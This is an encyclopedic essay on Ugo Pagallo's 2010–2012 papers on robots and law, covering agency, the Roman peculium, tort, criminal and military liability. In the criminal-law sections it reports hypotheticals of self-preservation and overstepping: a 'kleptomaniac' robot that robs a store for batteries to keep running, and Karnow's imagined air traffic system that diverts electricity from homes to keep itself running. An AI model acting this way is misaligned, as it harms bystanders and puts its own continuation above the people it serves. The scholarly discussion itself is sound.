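# Ugo Pagallo's early articles on robots and law (2010–2012)

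## The papers, their order and the debate they joined

Ugo Pagallo is a legal philosopher at the University of Turin's law school. He published a series of papers on robots and law between 2010 and 2012, and a book, *The Laws of Robots*, in 2013. In all the papers, he asks who is legally responsible when a robot buys something, breaks something or kills someone. He counts any machine that senses, thinks and acts as a robot, so his examples range from toys and surgical machines to weapons.

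Pagallo starts from the view that a robot cannot be guilty of anything. But it can act independently enough to complicate the rules on which humans are liable. Pagallo (2010) stated the novelty most boldly in *Robotrust and Legal Responsibility*, where he wrote that "for the first time" legal systems hold people responsible for what an artificial system decides on its own.

### Seven papers in three years

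Pagallo presented the first of these papers in Tarragona in April 2010 at Ethicomp, a conference series on the ethics of computing. "The Human Master with a Modern Slave?" (Pagallo 2010) examines how far the Roman law of slavery could guide lawyers who deal with autonomous machines. "Robotrust", on trust and liability, came out in a journal the same year. Four more papers followed in 2011. The best known, "Killers, fridges, and slaves" (Pagallo 2011), is a general survey. "The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto", whose title includes a Sicilian word for a junior mafioso, covers criminal law. "Robots of Just War" deals with military robots, and "Guns, Ships, and Chauffeurs" with civilian unmanned vehicles. The last paper in the series, "Three Roads to Complexity", followed in 2012.

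| Date | Paper | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | "The Human Master with a Modern Slave?" | Ethicomp 2010, Tarragona | Roman slavery as a model for robots |
| 2010 | "Robotrust and Legal Responsibility" | *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* | Trust, contracts and liability |
| January 2011 (online) | "Killers, Fridges, and Slaves" | *AI & Society* | General survey: crime, contract, harm |
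| 2011 | "The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto" | Ethicomp 2011 | Robots in criminal law |
| 2011 | "Robots of Just War" | *Philosophy & Technology* | Military robots and the laws of war |
| 2011 | "Guns, Ships, and Chauffeurs" | *Journal of Law, Information and Science* | Civilian unmanned vehicles |
| 2012 | "Three Roads to Complexity" | Volume from a workshop series on AI and legal complexity | Crimes, contracts and torts |

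The dates in the table give the order of publication, which differs from the order of writing. Pagallo submitted "Killers" on 17 November 2009, five months before the Tarragona conference. The journal accepted it on 5 December 2010 and put it online on 22 January 2011. He was already reading for it by 15 August 2009, the date he gives for his visits to two of its web sources. But the printed text also cites the Tarragona paper, so he must have revised it after submission, and nothing in print shows which sentences date from 2009 and which from 2010.

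The order of the papers matters for tracing how Pagallo's views developed. In the abstract of the Tarragona paper, he is wary of comparing robots to slaves. He warns that Roman law was far more complex than writers on robotics suppose, and that the comparison tempts people to understand robots too much on the model of humans. In "Killers" he is more favourable, and recommends an updated version of a Roman device for limiting a master's debts. Judging by publication dates, he came to accept the analogy within a year, but judging by the date of submission, he may instead have grown more doubtful of it. More probably, he held both opinions at once and stressed one or the other to suit the occasion. The acknowledgements of *The Laws of Robots* also suggest this, since he describes the papers there as preliminary stages of a single project that ran from 2009 to 2013.

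Similar caution applies to a difference in tense between two of the papers. The "Robotrust" abstract says that legal systems already hold people responsible for a machine's own decisions. "Killers", which came out later, says this will happen "very soon". The later wording fits Pagallo's argument better, because he spends much of "Killers" explaining why lawyers ought to create such a rule.

### The legal vocabulary

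Suppose a household robot does its owner's shopping. It orders coffee from an online grocer, rolls out to the gate to collect the parcel, and knocks over a passing cyclist on the way back.

The coffee order raises a question of legal agency, the capacity to act for someone else in a way that creates rights and duties for that person. If the robot has this capacity, its owner owes the grocer the price and can insist on delivery. Legal personhood would grant the robot much more, the status of holding its own rights and duties, as humans and companies do. The robot itself would then owe the price and could sue if the coffee never came.

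Scholars had discussed the larger grant, legal personhood, for years. The usual starting point is *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, a 1992 article by the American law professor Lawrence Solum. As *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* recounts, Solum ran two thought experiments, one about an AI that wants to serve as an independent trustee and one about an AI that claims constitutional rights. In "Killers" Pagallo cites Solum and leaves the matter open, since his own proposals need only agency. *Cognitive automata and the law* (Sartor, 2009), which appeared five weeks before Pagallo submitted "Killers", similarly argued that legal rules made for humans can apply to software agents even though the software has no rights or duties. Pagallo (2018) was still complaining that scholars and policymakers confuse agency and personhood.

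The debt to the grocer is a contractual obligation, a duty created by an agreement. Pagallo says little about the detailed terms of these agreements because a hospital buying a surgical robot agrees to very different terms from a parent buying a toy. The cyclist never agreed to anything, so any claim for the injury falls under extra-contractual liability, a duty, not based on an agreement, to compensate for harm. Lawyers in common-law countries, chiefly the English-speaking ones, call this tort.

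What the cyclist has to prove depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, the cyclist must show carelessness, for example that the owner sent the robot out knowing a sensor was broken. Strict liability requires no proof of intent or carelessness. Its standard case is liability for defective products, which Pagallo sees as the source of manufacturers' long and sometimes odd warning labels. He also lists intentional torts, which would cover an owner who steered the robot into the cyclist on purpose.

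Several people usually contribute to an accident. If a robotic vehicle hits a cyclist, the programmer who wrote the steering code, the factory that fitted the sensor, the owner who skipped the service and a cyclist looking at a phone may all share the blame. American and British courts use the doctrine of proximate cause to decide how far responsibility extends, and they can reduce the damages if the victim was also careless. Robots that learn make these rules harder to apply, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person could foresee, and Pagallo expects robots to learn behaviour from their surroundings that neither their users nor their designers can predict.

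### The positions he started from

Pagallo took his reason for beginning with law from Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology later at the New School in New York. In a 2007 workshop paper that Pagallo quotes in several places, Asaro observed that no moral theory is generally accepted, whereas law already has a working system for assigning agency and responsibility, so nobody has to wait for philosophers to settle what moral agency "really is". Asaro had similarly suggested, in an earlier paper on robot ethics, using legal theory to find ways to distribute responsibility in complex systems of people and machines.

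Asaro also stated the view that Pagallo wanted to get beyond: for lawyers, "robots are completely unremarkable technological artifacts, no different than toasters or cars". On this view, the ordinary rules on products apply if a robot hurts somebody. Fernando Barrio (2008), in *Autonomous Robots and the Law*, likewise wrote that most legal questions about robots came down to product liability, negligence and sometimes crime, with responsibility always on the programmer, manufacturer, seller or owner.

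In another passage that Pagallo quotes, Asaro considers robots that act on a person's behalf. Responsibility would fall on whoever gave the robot permission, and Asaro worries that such a rule could deter owners while shielding manufacturers whose poor designs caused the problem. In a later interview on Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots*, he said that product liability mostly applies to these systems "as it always has", with some hard cases to come. His paper *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* then treated liability as a central ethical issue for the regulation of such machines. Pagallo's disagreement with him is therefore narrower than the toaster comparison suggests, since both think that existing law covers today's simple robots and expect problems once robots act for people.

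A much more drastic diagnosis was already in print. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, predicted that useful programs would soon work in shifting groups, spread over many computers and written by many hands. If such a group did damage, every part of it would be a cause of the harm, and a court would have no sensible way to pick one out. Proximate cause would then be useless. Karnow, a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor, proposed to go round the problem with what he called the Turing Registry:

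1. A developer submits a program, and the Registry assesses what it can decide alone, how well it obeys remote instructions and how far it might stray from its task.
2. The developer pays a premium, which rises with the program's intelligence, because Karnow assumes that more intelligence brings more risk.
3. The Registry inserts an encrypted certificate into the program, and airlines, hotels and other sites admit only certified programs.
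4. If a certified program has a part in some disaster, the Registry pays, without asking whose fault it was.

One of Karnow's examples is a travel program that blocks out five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution. In "Killers", Pagallo refers to Karnow's scheme as an insurance model. Karnow denied that it was insurance in the traditional sense, since ordinary policies depend on findings about proximate cause. He also admitted that the Registry might do nothing for a neighbourhood that loses its electricity, and that a program that keeps rewriting itself may be hard to recognise as the one that was certified. Pagallo returned to Karnow in the "Picciotto Roboto" abstract, this time for his diagnosis that if nobody can foresee what harm a machine will do, it becomes hard to hold a human responsible on the ground of foreseeability.

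The comparison with slavery came from Andrew Katz, an English technology lawyer. His *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008) discusses software that trades: share-dealing programs, eBay's automatic bidding, and "sniping" services that bid in an auction's last moments. He thought that making the owner pay for everything works well while a program does one job within tight limits, but badly once programs negotiate freely with each other. If a faulty program starts to overpay wildly, should the sellers keep the money, even though they ought to have noticed that something was wrong? A closed exchange could settle such questions in its membership rules, but the market would be smaller and less efficient.

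Rome had faced a similar difficulty, because slaves ran shops, banks and estates, yet in law they were things and nobody could sue them. Roman lawyers made it safe to trade with slaves by using the *peculium*, property that a master let a slave manage and that often capped the master's liability. Katz proposed a modern register of software agents based on the *peculium*. It would list each agent's owner, the size of the fund backing the agent and the claims that might still be made on that fund, which a bank or insurer would guarantee. Owners who registered would have limited liability, except in cases such as fraud, while those who did not would be liable for whatever their software did. Katz thought his scheme could include Karnow's idea. An owner might begin by depositing the full sum and replace part of it with insurance as the risks became clearer.

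Katz wrote about software, and almost entirely about commercial dealings. Pagallo applied the idea to robots, and in "Killers" he does this partly by inserting the words "the robot" into a sentence he quotes from Katz. This is a bigger step than it looks, because the harm a trading program causes is mostly financial, while a robot can also hit a cyclist who has no contract with anyone and had no chance to consult the register.

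As background to all these proposals, Pagallo notes that German jurists were already writing on the law of automata in the 1890s, and he names Günther's *Das Automatenrecht* (1891), Schiller's *Rechtsverhältnisse des Automaten* (1898) and Neumond's *Der Automat* (1899). He uses them to show that lawyers have met new machines before and dealt with them by analogy. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because "Killers" takes no specific rule from any of the three. These jurists probably had coin-operated machines in mind. The historical records of the Austrian Patent Office include a grant of April 1890, with Berlin as the place, for an improvement to automatic selling machines, under the headings of haberdashery, smokers' goods and bar equipment. A machine that sells cigars for a coin raises the question of who makes the contract, but it does not learn, and Pagallo's own case rests on learning.

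### The three images

In "Killers", Pagallo organizes this debate around three images of the robot, as killer, fridge and slave. The title of the journal's special issue suggested the first two, and he added the third. He sees two uses for such comparisons. Lawyers can use them to fill gaps, so that when no rule mentions robots, they apply the rule for whatever robots most resemble. Theorists can use them to illustrate old problems about law in general. He tries the theoretical use first, on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them. Even rules this short leave gaps and contain vague key words such as "harm". Similarly, a supermarket's ban on pets leaves unclear whether a customer may bring in a snake. But he soon stops, remarking that scholars who pursue such questions for too long risk seizing up like Asimov's robots. The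 rest of the article uses the images as a lawyer would, to fill gaps in the law.

The killer stands for the robot as wrongdoer. The image comes from Asimov's stories, military robotics and a 1997 story by Richard Epstein in which the robot Robbie CX30 kills a man. Pagallo takes it for granted that machines can cause deaths, and uses the image to ask whether a robot could be morally to blame for a homicide.

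Pagallo borrows the fridge from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote that artificial companions can do their jobs "even if they have the intelligence of a refrigerator". He uses it as a sober reply to predictions such as those of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected intelligent machines to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. In legal terms, the fridge is equivalent to Asaro's toaster, an appliance with a manufacturer and an owner who can be sued when it fails.

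Katz compares robots to slaves, whom the law treated as things even though they made decisions that could bind their master to a bargain or injure a stranger. Pagallo states explicitly that the comparison concerns legal technique and that he does not recommend treating robots as slaves. He even suggests that the law might one day punish owners who wantonly destroy their own machines.

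## Trust, robot agency and criminal responsibility

"Robotrust" is Pagallo's word for trust relations that involve robots. An owner who sends a robot out for coffee trusts it to buy the right kind at a sensible price, and the robot may in turn rely on the grocer's ordering software. In the abstract of "Robotrust and Legal Responsibility", Pagallo allows for both relations but sets the difference aside, because the legal dispute will be between humans either way. If the robot orders four hundred bags, the owner and the grocer will argue about who pays. In his view, robots change how people share responsibility and risk.

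The article appeared in Taddeo's special issue *Trust in technology* (2010), when philosophers were debating e-trust, or trust formed in digital settings or involving artificial agents. In *The case for e-trust*, Taddeo and Floridi (2010) describe trust in general as a decision to depend on another agent's foreseeable behaviour. Foreseeability is a problem here, as it is in negligence law, because the robots Pagallo discusses are unpredictable.

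### Trust or mere reliance

Durante (2010) takes up this difficulty in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, the article printed just before Pagallo's. He asks whether people can trust artificial agents or can only rely on them, as they rely on a lift. He argues that trust requires incomplete information, because someone who knows nothing about the other party has no grounds for trust, and someone who knows exactly what the other will do has no need of it. People can therefore only rely on a fully predictable machine, but they may be able to trust one that can surprise them. Durante admits a limit to this, since a machine that adjusts the value of a variable may cope better with unexpected trouble, but if it rewrites its own code, the user may no longer be dealing with the same agent.

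Durante quotes the opposite view from the computer ethicists Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, who would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They point out that software can change itself several times during one slow exchange with a human, so its past good behaviour may be a poor guide to what it does next. They want developers to limit self-modifying code, including neural networks, for public safety, in almost everything except perhaps computer games.

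Another part of Durante's article helps to explain why Pagallo can leave this argument unsettled. Durante distinguishes three ways of securing a result that depends on somebody else, using the example of a music producer who has hired a band. The producer can make the band sign a contract, so that she is compensated if they fail to perform. She can have them mime to a recording, which prevents a bad show even if they are unfit to play. Or, if she wants to show that they are a great live band, she has to trust them. Durante thinks law works mainly like the contract, letting people deal with others they do not trust because somebody will pay if things go wrong. Similarly, the grocer can sell coffee to a robot without trusting it, as long as there is money behind the order, which Pagallo's updated *peculium* would supply.

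### Accountable but not guilty

Money cannot settle a criminal charge, so Pagallo has to say what sort of agent a robot is when he discusses crime. "Killers" begins with the usual view among criminal lawyers that robots cannot commit crimes because they have no intentions or consciousness. Many legal systems convict companies, which also have no minds of their own, but Pagallo argues that a company's guilt always derives from the humans behind it.

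He then argues that robots are agents all the same, because they meet three criteria. He credits these to a paper of 2000 by the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues, though they closely match the definitions that Floridi and Sanders gave in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004):

- An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. The shopping robot stops when a cyclist crosses its path.
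- An autonomous system can also change its state without a stimulus. The robot sets off for the gate when its own schedule tells it to.
- An adaptable system can change the rules by which its state changes. After several near misses, the robot starts to wait longer at the kerb.

Floridi and Sanders hold that whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. An owner who sees only the robot's behaviour sees it learn, while a programmer who can read its code may see a machine that follows rules and never adapts.

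Pagallo then argues that such a system can be the source of good or bad acts. Floridi and Sanders explain how this is possible without a mind. Observers set a threshold on something they can measure, such as the robot's speed near pedestrians. The robot is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Floridi and Sanders also compare artificial agents to dogs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* recounts. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life and another dog can wreck a garden, but people generally hold neither morally responsible. Pagallo makes the same comparison with animals and children.

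Pagallo uses "accountability" to mean that a robot can be the source of a bad act and open to correction without being open to blame. He takes the possible corrections from Floridi and Sanders, who write mainly about software. They say that people can monitor and modify the agent, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup, but that blaming it would be ridiculous. Pagallo uses the distinction to answer the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had asked who is to blame when HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills. On this view, HAL is accountable but not responsible. Dennett himself thought that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible, and that HAL would qualify.

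Pagallo continues that even if accountability is necessary for criminal guilt, it is not sufficient. A court must also be able to judge the accused morally, as it would judge a person. If judges ignored this requirement, they would return to the old practice of trying animals and even lifeless objects.

Finally, Pagallo asks what punishing a robot could achieve. He argues that retribution fails because a robot cannot pay a debt to society, and that reform fails because it cannot come to understand why it should not repeat a wrong. He also doubts that it makes sense to punish robots to deter humans.

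The case against retribution is the strongest of these. Other critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy add that a machine cannot suffer, so nobody can really punish it. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* later examined the resulting problem that people want somebody punished for a robot's wrongs but may find no suitable target.

The argument about reform is weaker. A court does not need the robot's remorse to prevent a second robbery, since a technician can modify the robot. Durante describes a sanction that does not depend on fear, in which each recorded betrayal lowers an agent's success rate, and therefore its chances to act, until it cannot act at all. But this is more like withdrawing a licence than punishing a crime. It suggests that people can correct robots without putting them on trial, which supports Pagallo's case.

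It is less clear that robots need a special concept of accountability. Manufacturers already recall, repair and scrap faulty cars without calling the cars accountable. Floridi and Sanders wanted the concept because they thought the search for an accountable human had become hopeless for some software. Pagallo adopts their concept but still looks for an accountable human. The concept mainly lets him acknowledge that robots do good and bad things without calling them guilty.

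### What unpredictability proves

Pagallo treats unpredictability as a consequence of his three criteria, and he cites it whenever he explains why robots are more than Asaro's toasters. But unpredictability alone is poor evidence of agency, since the weather is unpredictable too. It also depends on the observer, because a robot's behavior may surprise its owner but not its programmer.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, base an objection to Floridi and Sanders on this difference. They compare the user's and the designer's views of an artificial agent controlled by a table. They argue that if the agent cannot modify its table, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour, however clever or surprising it looks to the user.

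The robots Pagallo has in mind also surprise their designers, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. A designer who releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour has still made a choice, and lawmakers can attach a duty to that choice. Pagallo seems to accept this, because in "Picciotto Roboto" he cites the same three authors on the "strong moral responsibilities" of programmers and engineers. Unpredictability is therefore a better argument for a stricter duty on designers than for robot agency. This does little harm to Pagallo's position, because his main proposal, that people should be liable without fault for some of what their robots do, would make sense even if robots were not moral agents of any kind.

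Pagallo is inconsistent about whether robots are a source of moral agency. In section 3.1 of "Killers", he writes that their abilities suggest "a new source of moral agency". In section 4, where he argues that the law could protect robots from vandalism, he writes that "we reject the idea" that they are such a source, and refers the reader back to 3.1.

In the later remark, Pagallo most likely wrote "agency" where he meant "responsibility". In 3.1 he argues for the agency of robots but rejects their moral responsibility. With that one word changed, the sentence agrees with both 3.1 and his conclusion, where he again describes robots as sources of good and evil that bear no moral responsibility. The remark could instead be a concession to sceptics, meaning that even people who deny that robots are moral agents can agree that robots deserve some protection, but this reading fits 3.1 less well.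 The sentence also cites the Tarragona paper, so it is probably one of his later revisions, and he may not have checked it against the earlier section.

### The robber's tool and the robot that steals

In *Robotic Thugs*, presented at the Ethicomp conference in 2007, Reynolds and Ishikawa ask what it would take to arrest a robot and describe two cases. In "Picciotto Roboto", a gang uses robot security guards because they are less likely than humans to inform on their employers or skim from the goods. Companies were already selling robot security guards in Japan. Reynolds and Ishikawa regard this robot as an instrument, like a factory that makes illegal products, and suggest that the police might impound and auction it. In "The Robot Kleptomaniac", a robot with free will wants to keep running. When its power gets dangerously low, it plans a robbery and steals batteries from a convenience store.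 They think this robot is a more likely candidate for arrest, although its designer or owner might share the blame.

In his own paper on criminal law, Pagallo turns the gang's business into a bank robbery and adds a case from the 1990s, the Legal Tender project, which let people operate a robot remotely to alter supposedly genuine banknotes. That robot was plainly a tool, but theorists are tempted to see the kleptomaniac as more than that, and Pagallo discusses two who took the idea seriously. Asaro imagined autonomous robots that start accidental wars or even revolutions. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt described a machine that gives reasons for its behaviour and has beliefs about its own actions. Such a machine might have *mens rea*, the guilty mind that serious crimes usually require.

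Pagallo thinks the technology of the day gives no reason to go so far, and he returns to the gang's robot. For support, he cites the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who holds that moral agency requires consciousness. Himma is an odd choice, because if he is right, robots are not moral agents at all, and Floridi and Sanders, whom Pagallo cites with approval a few lines later, are wrong. This does not undermine Pagallo's argument, because he needs only the point on which both sides agree, that nobody should blame today's robots.

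The blame must then go to humans. In Epstein's story about the killer robot Robbie CX30, prosecutors charge the programmer with manslaughter, though the fault may lie with the company that promised a safe robot. Pagallo expects real cases to be harder, because robots disrupt both causation and culpability, on which a human's guilt depends. He borrows the phrase "failure of causation" from Karnow.

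Karnow explains that to decide whether a defendant caused an injury, an American court first asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act. If not, the court asks whether a reasonable person should have foreseen that type of harm. When an unforeseeable event intervenes, such as a freak storm, the court may treat it as a "superseding cause" and not hold the defendant liable.

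Karnow applies these questions to Alef, an imaginary air traffic system made up of many programs by many authors. Alef might mistake a plane's sudden loss of height for a fuel problem when the plane has just avoided a collision. It might also divert electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running. Karnow thinks courts should treat the particular mistake like unexpected fog and not hold the humans liable, because nobody could have foreseen it. Blaming the programs would not help either, since no court could identify which one caused the mistake.

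Karnow uses the heading "Failure of Causation" only for this last difficulty, picking out a program. Pagallo uses the phrase for the problem of foreseeing harm, and so conflates the two problems. The difference matters for robots because it may be impossible to foresee what a single security guard robot will do, but if it hurts someone, nobody has to search through a changing set of programs to find the machine that did it.

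Karnow also confined his argument to tort, and it works differently in a criminal trial. Because the gang intends the robbery, the prosecution does not need to show that the robbery was foreseeable. It would be harder to decide whether the gang is guilty of homicide if the robot unexpectedly kills a bank clerk. But Karnow mentions a Californian case in which the court held a robber liable although a police officer had fired the shot. By the same reasoning, a court could presumably hold the gang liable for a decision its robot made.

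A failure of causation would mainly benefit designers and owners who meant no harm. To convict them of manslaughter, a prosecutor would normally have to prove serious carelessness, which is difficult if nobody could have foreseen the death. Pagallo presents this as a gap in the law, but it may sometimes be the right result. A person who took every reasonable precaution should not go to prison, and the victim's family can still sue for compensation.

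The gap may also shrink with experience. Karnow notes that American bars were once not liable for customers they watched drive away drunk, but later sometimes were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than the programmer who released it had expected. People might have accepted his surprise as an excuse at the time, but they would not now. As robots become familiar, courts will probably expect designers and owners to foresee more of what the robots do.

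Abungu (2026) similarly proposes that tort law adapt foreseeability to AI agents rather than abandon it. Courts would use clear categories that favour the injured party to decide who owes a duty of care, but they would still look closely at the facts to decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. A criminal court could hardly adopt rules that favour the accuser, so Pagallo's problem will last longer in criminal law.

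### Robot soldiers

One of the real incidents in "Picciotto Roboto" occurred in October 2007, when a semi-automatic cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen. It is a poor example of a robot's decision, because investigators could ask the ordinary questions about how people had built and maintained the gun. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon works as designed and still picks the wrong target.

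*Robots of Just War* (Pagallo, 2011) deals with weapons of this kind, which Pagallo discussed again in the crimes chapter of his 2013 book. In the paper's abstract, he applies the main claim of "Robotrust" again, this time to political and military authorities, who he writes will be responsible for what an artificial soldier "autonomously decides to do".

He follows the traditional division between the causes that make a war just (*bellum iustum*) and the conduct that is lawful on the battlefield (*ius belli*). Most writers today call these *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*. The two questions are independent, since an army defending its country against invasion can still commit war crimes. They also tend to concern different people, because governments decide whether to go to war and commanders decide how to fight.

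The rules on conduct include discrimination, which requires soldiers to spare civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. In *Robots as weapons in just wars*, published in the same journal issue as Pagallo's article, Schulzke (2011) argues that robots can follow these rules at least as well as humans. Robots make mistakes, but they are free of most of the things that impair a soldier's judgment, and programmers can restrict them to the most clearly hostile targets. He advises against using them to fight insurgents, because the robots may alienate the local population and escalate the conflict.

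Robots could also make it harder to judge just cause. Asaro's accidental war would begin when a machine does something unexpected and another state takes it for an attack. Lawyers test a just cause by examining a government's reasons for going to war, but the robot's government would have none, because it never decided to fight.

Pagallo's claim that the authorities will answer for their robots also faces a well-known objection from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody, whether the programmer, the commander or the machine, could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly. One reply is that the commander is responsible for deciding to use the weapon. This is convincing if the commander knew the weapon was unreliable, but much less so if it had passed every test. Convicting the commander in the second case would impose strict liability for a war crime,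 which is far harsher than making a robot's owner pay for a damaged bicycle.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer Sparrow differently. They argue that the crucial moral question is whether such weapons redistribute the risks of war fairly, and expect that some will. If they are right, a state may use these weapons even where it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a particular death. But a court trying a commander for that death would still need a rule on when he is guilty.

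## Who pays when a robot makes a contract or causes harm

Private law is concerned with compensation, so a court can order an owner to pay for what a robot did without finding anyone guilty. In "Killers", Pagallo draws on the Roman *peculium* for a robot's contracts and on modern rules about children, animals, employees and dangerous activities for the injuries it causes.

### A fund for the robot

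Early Roman law let a master keep whatever his slave acquired but did not bind him to the slave's promises. In du Plessis's collection *New Frontiers* (2013), the historian Jean-Jacques Aubert explains that this was bad for anyone who needed to deal with slaves and made the slaves less useful to their masters. Some time between the late third and early first centuries BCE, the praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, began to let traders sue the master. One of the new lawsuits, the *actio de peculio*, allowed a trader to recover up to the value of the property the slave managed.

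Pagallo calls the *peculium* "a sort of proto-limited company". In his updated version, an owner who uses a robot for business sets money aside for it. The owner can lose only that money, while a grocer who deals with the robot, directly or through another robot, knows there is a fund to claim against. Pagallo also likes the idea because he fears that legislators worried about the risks of robots will discourage their use by putting too much of the burden on owners, rather than on producers and designers.

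He adds that robots will often do business in the physical world, which avoids the anonymity of the internet. But a grocer dealing with a robot in person still cannot tell how much money it has or who else has a claim on it. Katz, from whom Pagallo takes the idea, raised a similar difficulty about Rome in a footnote. The *peculium* legally belonged to the master and was valued only at the time of judgment, so it was unclear what stopped him from taking it back before then.

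Katz's proposed register would solve this problem for software, but it would need a lot of bookkeeping. After each transaction, somebody would have to record the most that the agent might still owe, then delete the entry once the time for claims had passed or both sides had confirmed they were satisfied. Pagallo mentions Katz's scheme only in passing, but without something like it, the fund offers the grocer little security.

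### When the master owed more

According to Pagallo, a master's liability stopped at the *peculium* "most of the time". Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from the second century CE, describes three situations in which it did not:

- If the master had told the slave to make the contract, he owed the whole debt, because the other party had relied on the master's credit.
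- If the master had put the slave in charge of a ship, a shop or some other business, he owed the whole of any debt the slave ran up for that business.
- If the master had profited from the deal, he owed the amount of his profit in full, and the rest only up to the value of the *peculium*.

In all other cases the master was liable only up to the value of the *peculium*, and he could normally first deduct whatever the slave owed him. If he knew that the slave was trading with part of the *peculium*, he lost this priority and had to share the trading capital and its profits with the other creditors in proportion to their claims.

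Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces, uses 5,000 to pay his master's creditor and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the lender the first 5,000 in full, but the other 5,000 only up to the value of the *peculium*. Repairs to the master's collapsing house also counted as profit to the master, and Katz notes that reasonable food and clothing for the slave did too. By analogy, a robot's owner would owe the full bill for its electricity.

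Book IV of the emperor Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook, repeats these rules almost unchanged. Both textbooks say that a creditor who could sue for the whole debt would be foolish to sue for the *peculium* instead.

Pagallo lists three of these lawsuits by their Latin names, as examples of how Roman law distinguished between kinds of slave and kinds of business. He does not mention that two of them, those concerning ships and shops, made the master liable for everything. This is a problem for his argument because the slaves he most admires were estate managers, bankers and merchants. Masters had presumably appointed many of them to run a business, and in those cases the cap did not apply.

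Heine and Quintavalla (2023) make a similar criticism in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*. They count six Roman remedies, three with unlimited and three with limited liability, and point out that the *peculium* was only a part of this system. They suggest that the owner of an AI system could be fully liable for tasks within the system's job, while liability for anything else might shift to the producer or programmer.

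The Roman rules would give the owner of a shopping robot less protection than Pagallo suggests. An owner who sends the robot out for coffee has ordered the purchase and owes the full price. A shopkeeper who leaves a robot in charge of the shop owes all the shop's debts. The cap would help only an owner whose robot trades on its own initiative with money set aside for it. Aubert attributes this difference to control, since a master who appointed a manager kept control of the business and guaranteed its debts in exchange. A cap therefore makes more sense the more independent the robot is. Pagallo expects robots to become more independent, so this would have been a better argument for him than his general claim about Roman masters.

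### Handing over the slave

The *peculium* dealt with contracts. If a slave stole something or injured somebody, the victim brought a noxal action, and a master who lost could pay the damages or hand over the slave. Gaius thought it unjust for a slave's misdeed to cause the master "any detriment beyond the loss of his body", meaning the slave's body. The claim also followed the slave, so a buyer could be sued for something the slave had done under a previous master.

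"Killers" does not discuss noxal surrender, though it is the closest Roman equivalent to a cap on liability for accidents. Katz mentions it and speculates that a robot's victim might have the right to take ownership of the robot. He also notes the main drawback, which is that the value of a surrendered slave had nothing to do with the amount of harm. A cheap robot can cause an injury that costs far more than the robot is worth, and the victim may not want the robot. Surrender would at least give owners a reason to keep valuable robots under control. If claims followed the robot to a new owner, buyers of used robots would also have to ask about past accidents.

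Roman law was stricter about some accidents. According to Justinian's textbook, if something thrown or poured out of a house injured a passer-by, the occupier was liable, even though the culprit was usually someone else, such as a slave. When a free person was hurt, the judge considered medical expenses and lost work. Shipowners and innkeepers were similarly liable for theft and deliberate damage by their staff, because they were considered in some sense at fault for employing such people. These rules resemble what Pagallo wants for robots more than the *peculium* does, since they protect strangers who never chose to deal with the household.

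They also support Pagallo's complaint in "The Human Master" that robotics experts oversimplify Roman law. He concludes that lawyers should use the analogy "cautiously", for legal and ethical reasons. He thinks it captures one important point, that the law needs some form of responsibility for the behaviour of others. But lawyers don't need Roman law for this, because modern law already makes parents and employers responsible for what other people do.

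Roman slaves commonly used the *peculium* to buy their freedom, so they had a strong motive not to waste it. Katz admits that it is hard to see how such incentives could apply to software. A robot loses nothing when its fund runs out, so any incentive to be careful has to apply to the owner or the designer.

### Children, animals, employees and dangerous activities

For harm outside contract, Pagallo begins with the ordinary rule that people pay for damage they cause through their own fault. He then lists exceptions, grouped as liability without fault, and asks which of them fits robots. The burden of proof matters most. A cyclist injured by a robot is unlikely to know why it swerved, so a rule that makes the owner explain can decide the case.

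| Model | What the responsible person must prove to escape liability | Kind of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Children | That the parent could not have prevented the child's act | Closer to presumed fault |
| Animals | That a fortuitous event caused the harm | Strict, with a narrow defence |
| Employees | No proof of care is enough if the employee caused the harm in the course of the job | Strict |
| Dangerous activities | In some legal systems, that the person took all appropriate measures to prevent harm | Closer to presumed fault where this defence exists |

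The last column is not Pagallo's, and it shows that his label is too broad. The law presumes that a parent was careless, but he escapes liability if he proves that the act was impossible to prevent, which in effect proves that he was not at fault. Likewise, someone who runs a dangerous activity escapes liability by proving that the precautions were adequate. Proof of care does not help an employer, or the keeper of an animal, who escapes only if a fortuitous event caused the harm.

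The parent's defence may still be hard to use. In *Robots as Products* (2013), the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini cites a 1976 Italian decision that held a parent liable for damage his child did while the parent was away on holiday. Bertolini explains that parents cannot supervise a child constantly, but they influence the child's character through education. This fits Pagallo's expectation that for robots in education and health care, the key legal point will be how people "educate, treat, or manage" them.

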